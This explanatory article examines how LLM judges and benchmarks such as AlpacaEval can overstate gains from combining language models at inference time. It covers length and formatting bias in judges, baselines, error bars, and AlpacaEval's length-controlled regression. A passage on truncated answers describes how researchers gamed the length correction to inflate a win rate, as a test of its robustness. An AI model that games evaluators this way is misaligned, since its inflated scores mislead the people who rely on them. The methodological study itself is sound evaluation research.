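# How judges and benchmarks can overstate the gains from combining language models at inference time

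## How language models are combined at inference time and how the result is scored

Inference-time model combination uses two or more language models to generate one answer, without changing their weights. It is usually meant to reduce the training needed, by having a small model that already follows instructions steer a large one that does not. Papers on these methods often report large gains, but part of a gain can come from how the researchers scored the answers or what they compared them with.

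### Next-token probabilities, base models and tuned models

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. If there are only two tokens, with logits 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%; adding 2 to the lower logit swaps the probabilities. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model repeats the process for the next one. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) survey such procedures in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* and note that commercial interfaces increasingly withhold the probabilities, which rules out many methods that read or alter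 them.

A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. It may contain a great deal of knowledge and still answer badly, because it has not been trained to respond to questions. Instruction tuning trains the model further on examples of requests with good responses. Reinforcement learning often follows, with a reward based on human preferences. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked a base model and a tuned model for three ways in which central-bank bond purchases affect daily life. The base model, LLaMA-13B, produced variations on the phrase "increasing the money supply", whereas Vicuna-13B, the same model after tuning on conversations, explained interest rates, inflation and employment. People strongly prefer tuned models, but Zheng and colleagues observe that standard tests such as MMLU,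 a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, barely distinguish them from base models.

If tuning mostly changes how a model answers, and knowledge comes mostly from the earlier training, then a small tuned model (the guidance model) might be able to steer how a large base model answers. *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) starts from this idea, with the practical aim of saving computation. Developers have to repeat the tuning for every size of model, and for one model with 405 billion parameters the reinforcement-learning stage alone took 11,776 GPU-hours. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) adds another motivation, which is that outsiders cannot tune a model whose owner keeps its weights private.

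The same idea also makes these methods hard to score. A small model that passes on only tone and format will still raise the large model's results a lot on any test where tone and format affect the score.

### The main kinds of combination

Two surveys, *Merge, Ensemble, and Cooperate!* (2024) and *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025), group methods by whether they act before, during or after generation. Before generation, a router sends each question to the model that seems best suited. That model writes the whole answer, so no outputs are combined. The other methods fall roughly into four kinds.

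- Logit arithmetic adds or subtracts the logits of several models at each step and picks the next token from the result. Proxy-tuning, the method of Liu and colleagues, shifts a large base model by the difference between a small tuned model and its untuned version; the models must share a vocabulary.
- Token insertion lets the base model write until it becomes unsure, meaning that its most probable token falls below some threshold. The guidance model then supplies a word and the base model carries on. Because the models exchange text and not logits, they can come from different families.
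- Reward-guided search uses a reward signal, often from a separate model that gives a piece of text a number for quality, to choose among candidate tokens, passages or whole answers. The simplest version, best-of-N, generates N complete answers and keeps the one with the highest number.
- Merging works on finished answers. Several models each write a full response, and one model reads them all and composes a single reply.

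Guided decoding is any method in which one model or reward signal influences which tokens or passages another model produces. It includes logit arithmetic, token insertion and most reward-guided search.

### Three ways of scoring an answer

Exact-match accuracy is the share of answers that agree with a stored reference answer. Liu and colleagues scored trivia this way, accepting listed aliases of the right name. For arithmetic, Fei and colleagues took the last number in the response as the model's answer, so the score can still depend on wording. In one of their sample questions, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a team, 26 get a callback, and the solver has to say how many do not. The correct answer is 17, but a response that ended "so 17 of the 43 missed out" would score zero because its last number is 43.

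Many requests, such as one for a travel blog post, have no reference answer. Researchers often evaluate responses to these with an LLM judge, a language model that scores answers or picks the better of two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a typical scoring template, in which the judge rates an answer from 1 to 10 on helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 as a judge agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. They also warn that scores can miss subtle differences between two systems and can shift when the judge model changes. Researchers can also give the judge a reference answer where one exists, which sharply reduced GPT-4's errors in grading mathematics.

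The third method is the pairwise win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers a system's answer to that of a fixed reference system. AlpacaEval, the best-known benchmark of this type, has 805 instructions. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), the judge receives both answers in random order and outputs a probability that the evaluated system's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of those probabilities. A system compared with itself scores 50%, so a score of 50% means parity with the reference, not that half the answers are correct. A win rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the reference system is named.

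The kind of task matters as much as the scoring method. A knowledge-based task has a checkable answer that requires facts or reasoning, however it is worded. On a stylistic task, tone, format and willingness to answer account for most of the score. ToxiGen, which Liu and colleagues used as a test, is almost purely stylistic. The prompt is a list of hateful statements, and the model passes by not continuing the list, but a base model is trained only to continue text.

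### Artifacts

An artifact is a rise in a score caused by the measurement method rather than by the ability the score is meant to measure. Artifacts can come from the judge, the choice and format of the tasks, or the baseline system.

Dubois and colleagues raised a single model's win rate under a judge from 22.9% to 64.3% just by asking the model for detailed answers instead of concise ones.

A task benchmark can overstate the gain from guidance if it rewards a format that only the guidance model has learned. When Liu and colleagues used a small model tuned on arithmetic problems to steer large base models, more than 99.7% of the outputs put the final answer after four hash marks, a format that only the small model had seen in tuning. A scorer that looked for those marks would mark the unsteered base model wrong even when its arithmetic was correct.

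A gain is the difference between a combined system's score and a baseline's score, so a weak baseline makes the gain larger. Researchers can weaken the baseline unintentionally, for example by giving every system the same prompt when that prompt happens to suit tuned models.

A rise in score can be partly an artifact and partly a real improvement, and the practical problem is to find out how much of it comes from each.

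### Four comparisons that a claim needs

The first baseline for a combination is the base model, properly prompted. Elicitation is the prompt, examples and answer format used to get a model to show what it can do, and base models depend on it heavily. If a combination beats the base model with a bare prompt, the result shows only that the combination supplies something the prompt did not. If it also beats the base model with a few worked examples in the prompt, its guidance does more than explain what an answer should look like.

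The combination should also be compared with the guidance model alone, since beating it shows that the large model contributed something. The programming experiments of Liu and colleagues show why this comparison belongs in the table, though it is easy to overlook because the small model is supposed to be the weaker one. They steered a base model of 13 billion parameters (13B) with a 7B model specialised in code. The figures are the estimated percentage of problems that at least one of ten attempts solves.

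| System | CodexEval | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 13B base model alone | 33.7 | 26.2 |
| 7B code model alone | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| Combination | 65.7 | 42.8 |
| 13B model tuned directly on code | 78.6 | 56.9 |

The combination scores 32 points higher than the base model on one benchmark and almost 17 points higher on the other, but it scores lower on both than the 7B model that provides the guidance. Running the small model alone would therefore have been a better way to get working code, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the combination usually did not outperform it in this setting.

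The combination is supposed to replace the directly tuned large model, which *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) treats as the upper bound. A combination would be worth having if it came close to that model at a much lower cost. Beating it would suggest that direct tuning damages something the combination preserves. Researchers often express closeness as the gap closed, which is the combination's improvement over the base model divided by the improvement from direct tuning. On DS-1000, the combination closes 54% of the gap (16.6 divided by 30.7), but the 7B code model used for guidance closes 89% on its own. The measure is therefore informative only alongside the guidance model's own score.

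The last baseline is a single model given the same compute. Proxy-tuning runs three models for every token it produces. Best-of-N generates N times as many output tokens as a single answer, as Welleck and colleagues explain, and scoring the answers takes further compute. In one timing test by Fei and colleagues, 100 arithmetic questions took 286 seconds with their token-insertion method and 5,330 seconds with proxy-tuning, though they ran both through an interface without the usual caching. A single model could use that time to answer each question several times and take the most common answer. If the combination still scores higher, the second model has added something that more attempts by one model do not. Token counts alone are a poor basis for this comparison, because a token from a 70B model takes far more compute than one from a 7B model. This baseline is also the one most likely to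 be missing. Gan and colleagues, for example, compared against the base model, the guidance model and the directly tuned model, but not against a single model with matched compute.

The best single component is the model in the combination that scores highest when run alone. A combination that does not beat it has shown no quality benefit on that task. The combination might still have some value across many tasks if the best component varies and nobody can predict which it will be.

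### How much of a difference is chance

A benchmark contains a limited number of questions, and another set of equal difficulty would have given a slightly different score. For a proportion p measured on n questions the standard error is

sqrt(p(1 − p)/n),

and a 95% confidence interval runs about 1.96 standard errors to either side. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error beside every score. At n = 100, the size of the samples in the main experiments of Gan and colleagues, a score of 50% has a standard error of 5 points and an interval from roughly 40% to 60%. At n = 805, the size of AlpacaEval, the standard error falls to 1.8 points and the interval runs from about 46.5% to 53.5%. (AlpacaEval's judge outputs probabilities and not plain wins and losses, so the formula somewhat overstates the noise there.)

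In the code results above, the combination's 3-point deficit on CodexEval, also known as HumanEval, may well be chance, because the benchmark has only 164 problems and each score has a standard error of up to about 4 points. The deficit of nearly 11 points on DS-1000, which has 1,000 problems, is too large to be chance.

When two systems answer different questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error about 1.4 times that of one score, because it includes the noise in both. Systems that answer the same questions can be compared more precisely. Hard questions tend to be hard for both, and subtracting the scores question by question cancels that shared variation. Suppose system A gets 50 of 100 questions right and system B gets 60. Treating the scores as separate samples gives the 10-point difference a standard error of 7 points, so it is not significant at the usual threshold.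 But if the systems disagreed on only 20 questions, of which B got 15 right and A got 5, a paired comparison lowers the standard error to 4.4 points, and the difference is significant. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that on HumanEval two typical models must differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired test and by 8 in a paired one. Averaging over repeated answers to each question lowers that to between 2 and 4. In Miller's worked example, a paired test needs about 1,000 questions to detect a 3-point difference four times out of five.

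If anything, these intervals are too narrow. In simulations, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that nominal 95% intervals at n = 100 contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For small samples, they recommend the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Standard errors also don't measure bias. If a judge favours long answers, increasing the sample from 805 prompts to 80,000 narrows the interval but doesn't remove the bias.

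Each verdict in a win rate compares two answers to the same prompt, but a paper comparing two systems usually reports each one's win rate against a third, the reference. As Wang points out, the difference between two similar systems may be far less noisy than the difference between either one and the reference, so the two published win rates are not enough to determine which system is better. Answering that requires the verdicts for each prompt or a direct comparison of the two systems.

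## How LLM judges respond to length and style

LLM judges may favour long or neatly formatted answers. People often prefer longer answers too, sometimes with good reason, so a high win rate for longer answers doesn't prove that a judge is biased. Researchers have to separate the effect of length itself from the effect of the extra information that long answers tend to contain.

### Padding answers and cutting them short

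One way to test a judge for bias is to edit an answer while keeping its content the same. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) start with two answers to a mathematics or science question and have GPT-4o lengthen one of them without adding information. In their example, a three-line calculation of a dot product becomes a chatty paragraph that reaches the same result, 11. They then check whether the judge's verdict changes, and also have it judge the unedited pair again, because some verdicts change even when the answers don't. The method can miss moderate biases, since a judge that favors length will still pick the shorter answer if it is clearly better.

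*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used pairs of answers that ought to tie. For each of 50 questions, a model wrote a short answer and an expanded version that added elaboration but no new facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. The bias score is the share of pairs where the judge picks the longer answer minus the share where it picks the shorter one, so 0 means no preference and +1 means the longer answer always wins.

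A second test checks whether judges choose a complete answer over a truncated one. Soumik took 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, and cut each to about 40% of its length at a sentence boundary. The longer version is always the correct choice, so a judge that only counted words would also get a perfect score, and a high score doesn't rule out length bias. The test is more useful for judges that didn't favour padded answers, because it shows whether they simply favour short ones.

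The table shows the results with a plain prompt, then the padding scores under two methods meant to make the judge more reliable.

| Judge | Padding, plain prompt | Padding, step-by-step reasoning | Padding, combined method | Complete answer chosen, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
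| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

If a tie counts as half a win, a score of +0.40 is equivalent to a win rate of 70%, and −0.12 to 44%. So with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, a system could reach a win rate of about 70% against its own earlier answers just by making them longer.

With only 50 pairs, each score has a standard error of up to 0.14. The scores for Llama and Gemini Pro are well above zero, and the score for Gemini Flash is borderline. Claude's −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one, which could easily be chance. The results show that, under a plain prompt, Claude and GPT-4o lack the strong preference for longer answers seen in Llama and Gemini Pro, but they don't establish that Claude prefers shorter answers.

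The test is also flawed because the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original in 16 of the 50 pairs. Soumik scored every pair by actual length, so in those 16 the longer answer was the unpadded original.

### What the mitigations achieved

Soumik compared several ways of improving a judge. One is to ask for each verdict twice, once with the answers in each order, and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. Another is to give the judge a rubric of five criteria, including completeness. A third is to have it reason step by step before deciding. A combined method uses all three.

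Soumik tested the methods by measuring how often each judge agreed with human preferences on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues introduced. The combined method raised Claude's agreement from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%, and both gains remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Llama's agreement rose by 4.5 points, which was not significant after the correction, while Gemini Pro's and GPT-4o's hardly changed. Even the best configuration disagreed with people on 29% of the comparisons.

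Neither method in the table reduced the judges' average preference for length. The average padding score across the five judges rose from +0.18 with a plain prompt to +0.30 with step-by-step reasoning and +0.33 with the combined method. Of the ten individual scores under the two methods, eight were higher than the same judge's plain-prompt score, one was unchanged and one was lower. Soumik suggests that elaborate prompts may lead judges to see the longer answer as more thorough. Asking the judge to rate completeness could well have the same effect. Whatever the cause, better agreement with people does not show that a judge has become less sensitive to length.

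The effect of swapping the order of the answers depends on how often a tie is the right verdict. In the MT-Bench sample, people called a tie in 24% of cases, while four of the five LLM judges did so in only 3 to 4%, so swapping could help by producing more ties. In the LLMBar benchmark, one answer is always better and the other is superficially attractive. Swapping lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on LLMBar from 73.4% to 62.3% because it turned correct verdicts into ties. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on the same benchmark from 74% to 87%.

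### Judges compared with human annotators

Real answers, unlike artificially padded ones, differ in content as well as length, so researchers need human verdicts on the same pairs that the models judge. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected such verdicts in *PRIMEAPE* for 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Annotators and twelve judge models chose the better answer or a tie on five criteria (relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality).

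On average, the judges favoured the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, and the human annotators did so in 60.2%. People therefore share most of the judges' preference for length, and the gap between them is about 5 points. The gap ranges from +11.3 points for GPT-4o-mini to −2.0 for Phi-4-mini, a small model that often failed to give a valid verdict. Leaving out the three judges with that problem raises the average gap to 6.5 points.

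Judges' excess preference for longer answers, compared with annotators', also grows with the difference in length. On overall quality, the two groups favoured the longer answer about equally often when the lengths differed by less than 25%. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges favoured it 9.1 points more often than annotators did. Mikhailov and colleagues acknowledge that length and content vary together in these pairs, so some of the gap could be because judges value the additional content more than annotators do.

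Pairs that annotators called ties are stronger evidence, because there is no clear difference in quality for the judge to follow. When the annotator chose a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. These figures exclude cases in which the judge also called a tie, so they show which answer judges favor when they disagree with annotators, not how often they disagree. Only one annotator labelled each pair, though a second person reviewed the label, and a "tie" could still hide a small advantage for one side. Even so, a lean this large is hard to explain without some preference for length.

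In some settings, judges favour longer answers less than people do. With French answers, judges favoured length less than people did when rating relevance (by 10.5 points) but more when rating naturalness (by 12.6 points). GPT-5 favoured longer answers less than annotators did in English and more in Spanish. The French sample has just 103 pairs from 19 instructions, so its exact figures deserve little weight, but it would be unsafe to assume that one correction for length suits every judge and task.

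Three of the judges appear in both studies, but the results agree for only one of them. Llama 3.3 70B strongly prefers length in both, scoring +0.44 on Soumik's padded pairs and 9.9 points above people on the real answers in PRIMEAPE. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.40 on the padded pairs but only 2.8 points above people on real answers. Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12 on the padded pairs but 6.6 points above people on real answers. One possible reason for the mismatch is that a Gemini model wrote the padding, which another Gemini model may rate more favorably. Passing a padding test therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge will be neutral on real answers. Both studies used judges released in 2025 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently.

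Mikhailov and colleagues found that a panel of judges does not average out such quirks. The five best judges agreed with one another more than with human annotators. Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.46 among the judges and 0.28 between judges and annotators. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five judges gave the same verdict and the human annotator gave another. A majority vote of the five did slightly worse than the best single judge.

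Reading a judge's explanation doesn't expose its errors. When a judge's verdict differed from the human one, its explanation was a coherent argument for the wrong choice. People who read only the explanation could infer the judge's verdict in 87% of cases and the human verdict in 2%.

### The order of the answers

Judges can also favour whichever answer comes first. Soumik tested this by showing each judge two identical answers and found a bias of at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to +1. Mikhailov and colleagues showed judges real pairs in both orders and found an average bias of +0.14 towards the first answer. The bias was +0.48 for one 7B model and almost zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Llama 3.3 70B, which looked neutral on identical answers, had a bias of +0.19 on real ones. Judges can easily call identical answers a tie, so such pairs are probably a poor test of this bias.

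Verdicts can be unstable even when the average bias is small. On average, the judges gave the same verdict in both answer orders only 64.8% of the time, though Claude did so 87.4% of the time.

Position bias is less likely than length bias to inflate a published gain. AlpacaEval randomises the order of the answers, so a judge that prefers the first one helps each system equally often. This moves the win rate closer to 50%, which hides real differences but does not create false ones. Random order does not correct for length bias, because a judge that prefers longer answers will favour them in either position.

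### Cases in which scores barely follow length

Some studies find little relation between length and score. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), a study of models in materials science, reports that the correlation between an answer's length and the judge's score never exceeded 0.15, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Answers with the top score were shorter than those scored one point lower. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of the specialised models but did not score higher.

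A judge that has to look for particular content is presumably less able to reward length by itself. In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score long research reports on 101 specific items, with notes from a domain expert on what an adequate report has to cover. Adding the experts' notes raised the average correlation with human ratings from 0.64 to 0.73. As with Soumik's mitigations, though, closer agreement with people doesn't show that length has less effect on the judge's scores.

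*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports correlations of 0.09 and −0.11 between answer length and the scores given by two small judges. This is weak evidence that judges don't favor longer answers, because all the answers came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and half were no longer than 77 characters, so there was hardly any padding to reward. Human ratings of the same answers correlated with length at 0.16, higher than either judge's scores did.

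*MMReview* (2025) found that language models used for peer review tended to give longer manuscripts higher scores, which often did not match human reviewers' scores.

A judge may favour longer answers even when the correlation between length and score is near zero. If the longer answers were slightly worse, a slight preference for length could cancel out the difference in quality. Ruling this out requires an edit that changes length but not content, or a comparison with human verdicts. The materials-science judge also scored answers individually, on specialised questions, so its result is weak evidence about pairwise verdicts on open requests like those in AlpacaEval.

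### Formatting, tone and correctness

In Soumik's data, formatting matters more than length. Each judge compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold text. Each of the 50 pairs appeared in both orders. The scores in favour of markdown were +0.76 for Gemini Pro, +0.72 for Gemini Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. With ties counted as half a win, +0.76 corresponds to an 88% win rate for markdown.

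Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it might be reasonable. To check, Soumik and a volunteer chose between the two versions in each of 30 pairs without knowing which the judges had preferred. They picked markdown 57% of the time and agreed with each other on 53% of the pairs, both close to chance. On the same pairs, GPT-4o picked markdown 53% of the time, while four other judges picked it between 73% and 97% of the time, with Gemini Pro the highest. Two annotators, one of them the author, are too few to estimate the human rate precisely, but even if it were 70%, Gemini Pro's rate would be 27 points higher.

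The preference for markdown depends heavily on the subject. Gemini Pro and Claude chose markdown for every mathematics question, but on creative writing Claude had no preference and GPT-4o favoured plain prose. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the preference, from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude. For Claude, the same instruction moved the padding score from slightly negative to slightly positive, so a fix for one bias can have an unwanted effect on another.

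Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested whether the systems that LLM judges prefer also know more, which the experiments above did not. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, they assembled SOS-Bench, a large collection of existing tests of world knowledge, safety and instruction following, and compared models' results on it with LLM judges' preferences. They found no correlation between the two and concluded that judges put style ahead of factuality and safety.

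Because win rates don't correlate with SOS-Bench scores across models, a higher win rate is poor evidence of more knowledge, better instruction following or greater safety. A paper that claims those benefits for a combination of models has to test them directly. The judge's individual verdicts may still be right, since a prompt such as a request for a travel blog post tests little of what SOS-Bench measures.

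People can make the same mistake. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated these models as competitive with ChatGPT. But on tests with checkable answers, the models closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training examples covered well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its factual accuracy, and the raters mostly missed the difference.

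Crowd workers rated the imitation models highly, and a judge that agreed with them perfectly would have done the same. Agreement with humans is therefore limited evidence that a judge is reliable. Human ratings are a good standard for whether people like an answer, but to assess factual claims, annotators need time to check them, relevant expertise or a reference answer.

### Why combined models are exposed

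In guided decoding, as in the imitation experiment, a model without much extra knowledge gives another model a new style of answering. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base models with their tuned versions token by token. The two had the same most probable token at most positions, and most of the differences were in stylistic tokens such as discourse markers and safety disclaimers.

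A method that transfers those differences to a large base model will therefore have much of its effect on how the answer opens, whether it uses a list, how it hedges and where it stops. Logit arithmetic transfers them directly. Token insertion can do so by letting the guidance model supply the first words of an answer or list item. In both cases, the large model may contribute nearly all the facts, but the answer would still look to the judge like a tuned model's work.

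A small intervention can change the length of a model's answers, because the model ends each answer with a special end token, which has a logit like any other. If a model has a 1% chance of stopping at every step, its answers average 100 tokens. (Real models are more likely to stop at the end of a thought, but the arithmetic is similar.) Lowering the end token's logit by 0.7 roughly halves that chance, and the average answer grows to about 200 tokens. At that ratio, the judges in PRIMEAPE favoured the longer answer 9 points more often than people did. Guidance may also stop a base model from rambling, in which case a judge that favours longer answers would understate the improvement.

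Judges are partly right to reward style, because an answer that addresses the question, has a readable layout and ends when it is finished is more useful than one that drifts into unrelated text. But the guidance model can already do these things alone. Style can therefore inflate a win over the base model more than a win over the guidance model, whose answers have much the same tone and format as the combined system's. Their lengths can still differ, so that comparison should also control for length, for example with a regression that estimates the win rate for answers of equal length.

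## AlpacaEval and the length-controlled win rate

Since 2024, AlpacaEval has reported both a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which estimates how a system would have done if its answers had been as long as the reference model's. This adjustment removes much of the reward for longer answers, but it can also remove credit for useful detail. It doesn't correct for formatting, tone or a judge's preference for models similar to itself.

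### The benchmark and its reference system

AlpacaEval started as a development tool for Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. Its 805 instructions come from five older test sets (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024, *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*). The largest contributes 252 practical tasks, such as writing emails and code, and another contributes 156 queries that real users had posted online. The designers did not correct for length because, in the data they analysed, people preferred long answers much as the judge did. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that when AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the judge's preference, probably further than they could have with human readers.

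AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo (the November 2023 preview) as both the reference and the judge. The earlier version used a much weaker reference, text-davinci-003, which led to much higher scores. In *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama-2-70B on rewritten web text and scored it under both versions. The model won 91.7% of comparisons against text-davinci-003 and 12.1% against GPT-4 Turbo.

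A single sentence in the prompt can also change the raw win rate a lot. GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.9% when asked for concise answers and 64.3% when asked for detailed ones. (Its ordinary answers score 50% because they are the reference.) Weaker models also gained from the request for detail. Claude 2.1 rose from 15.7% to 24.4%, passing Mixtral 8x7B's normal score of 18.3%.

### How the control works

The control starts from a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a win from a sum of terms. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns the sum s into a probability. A sum of 0 gives 50%, a positive sum gives more and a negative sum less. For a system m, the reference b and an instruction x, Dubois and colleagues use

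P(m wins) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d/σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x].

- The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the system's general advantage or disadvantage against the reference.
- The length term contains d, the length of the system's answer minus the length of the reference's, and σ, the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts on this system follow length.
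- In the instruction term, γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the reference, and the ψ values measure how much each system's results depend on that difficulty. The reference might be unusually good at coding questions, for example.

Dubois and colleagues first fit the regression to all systems on the leaderboard together to estimate γ_x for each of the 805 instructions. They then keep those values fixed and fit the other coefficients for one system at a time. This way, adding a new system doesn't change the scores already on the leaderboard.

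To calculate the controlled win rate, length-controlled AlpacaEval sets the length term to zero, computes the probability of a win on each instruction from the other two terms, and averages the results. The result still behaves like a win rate, in that the reference scores 50% against itself and swapping the two systems turns 40% into 60%.

Suppose that, ignoring the instruction term, a system has a model term of −0.4, a length coefficient of 0.8 and answers one standard deviation longer than the reference's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the length term is 0.61 and the sum is 0.21, which gives a raw win rate of about 55%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the controlled win rate is about 40%. The system appears to beat the reference, but the regression predicts that it would lose at equal length. Because tanh levels off, even longer answers would raise the raw win rate only a little,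 to 59% at two standard deviations and never above 60%.

The regression can estimate φ only if the length difference varies from prompt to prompt, because it compares the system's results on prompts where its answers were relatively long with its results where they were relatively short. If every answer were longer than the reference's by the same amount, the length term would be constant, and the regression could not separate the effect of length from that of the model. Real systems vary enough to avoid this, but the estimate still depends on differences between prompts that were not randomly assigned. For example, a system may write more on the subjects it knows best, and the regression would then count some of its knowledge as an effect of length.

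### What happens to the verbosity gains

The table gives the win rates that Dubois and colleagues measured for six models under three prompts (concise, ordinary and detailed), before and after length control.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Ordinary: raw | Ordinary: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
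| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the control shrinks the range from 41 points to 10. It removes nearly all of the 14-point gain from asking for detail but leaves 8 of the 27 points lost by asking for brevity. Some of the remaining loss may be deserved, since a very short answer can leave out something the user needed. The control works best on Mixtral, whose range falls from 11 points to less than 1.

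The other four models show much less improvement when the range is measured in points. It falls only from 15 to 12 for Claude 2.1 and grows slightly for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 5.4 to 6.2. Dubois and colleagues instead measure the spread relative to each model's score, which falls from 25% to 10% on average. Their measure is fair because the control roughly doubles the weaker models' scores, so a given number of points means less. But papers usually report gains in points, and asking for detail still adds 5 points to Claude 2.1's controlled win rate. A combined system that beats its baseline by that much may simply be giving more thorough answers because of the guidance model's influence.

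### Truncated answers and regularisation

A developer could try to exploit the length correction by making bad answers very short. Dubois and colleagues tested this by cutting almost all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the reference answers and about the same length. The resulting system had a raw win rate of 3.7%. Because shortness coincided almost perfectly with losing, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted that the system would do well at equal length. Its length-controlled win rate was 25.9%.

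To prevent this, the published version regularises φ by penalising large values of that coefficient during fitting. Where length and quality explain the losses equally well, the penalty makes the regression attribute the losses to the model term first. The truncated system's controlled win rate falls to 12.2%. Dubois and colleagues report that the penalty is too weak to noticeably affect ordinary systems.

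The truncated system's length-controlled win rate is still more than three times its raw win rate, so the correction remains exploitable to some degree. The attack would be a poor way to cheat, because every untouched version of GPT-4 on the leaderboard had a length-controlled win rate of at least 30%, more than the attack achieved even without the penalty. But it still shows how the regression can go wrong when answers are short because they are bad. A combination method that sometimes stops in the middle of an answer could gain undeserved credit in the same way, though less of it.

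Dubois and colleagues also compared their method with two simpler corrections. A length-balanced win rate averages results separately for prompts where the system's answer is longer than the reference's and prompts where it is shorter, then weights the two averages equally. It raised the truncated system's score by 40.8 points, against 8.5 for the regularised regression. A length-normalised win rate divides the raw score by a function of the average length difference. It was less affected by truncation, with a rise of only 3.6 points, but more affected by requests for brevity or detail. It also lacks the convenient properties of a win rate, such as the two systems' scores adding up to 100%.

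### Changes in the leaderboard

The main evidence that length control improves AlpacaEval's ranking comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Dubois and colleagues found that length control raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models that appear on both. If there are no ties, a model's two ranks typically differ by about 3.8 places at a correlation of 0.94 and about 2.2 places at 0.98. The improvement is fairly large, but it is based on few models, and its p-value of 0.07 is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

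A high correlation across very unequal models is also weak evidence that AlpacaEval can detect small differences. Models ranging from Alpaca 7B to GPT-4 Turbo are easy to put in roughly the right order. Papers on combining models usually compare similar systems, such as the same base model with two decoding methods, and rankings that differ by two places could easily put such a pair in opposite orders. Even a perfect match with Arena would only show that AlpacaEval agrees with Arena's voters, who have their own preferences about length and style.

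On the March 2024 leaderboard, the length correction raised the win rates of all 11 systems with shorter answers than GPT-4 Turbo, the reference, and lowered those of all three with longer answers, among the 14 highest-placed systems after the reference. Two of the 14 used best-of-16 (best-of-N with 16 answers), and the correction raised one's win rate and lowered the other's.

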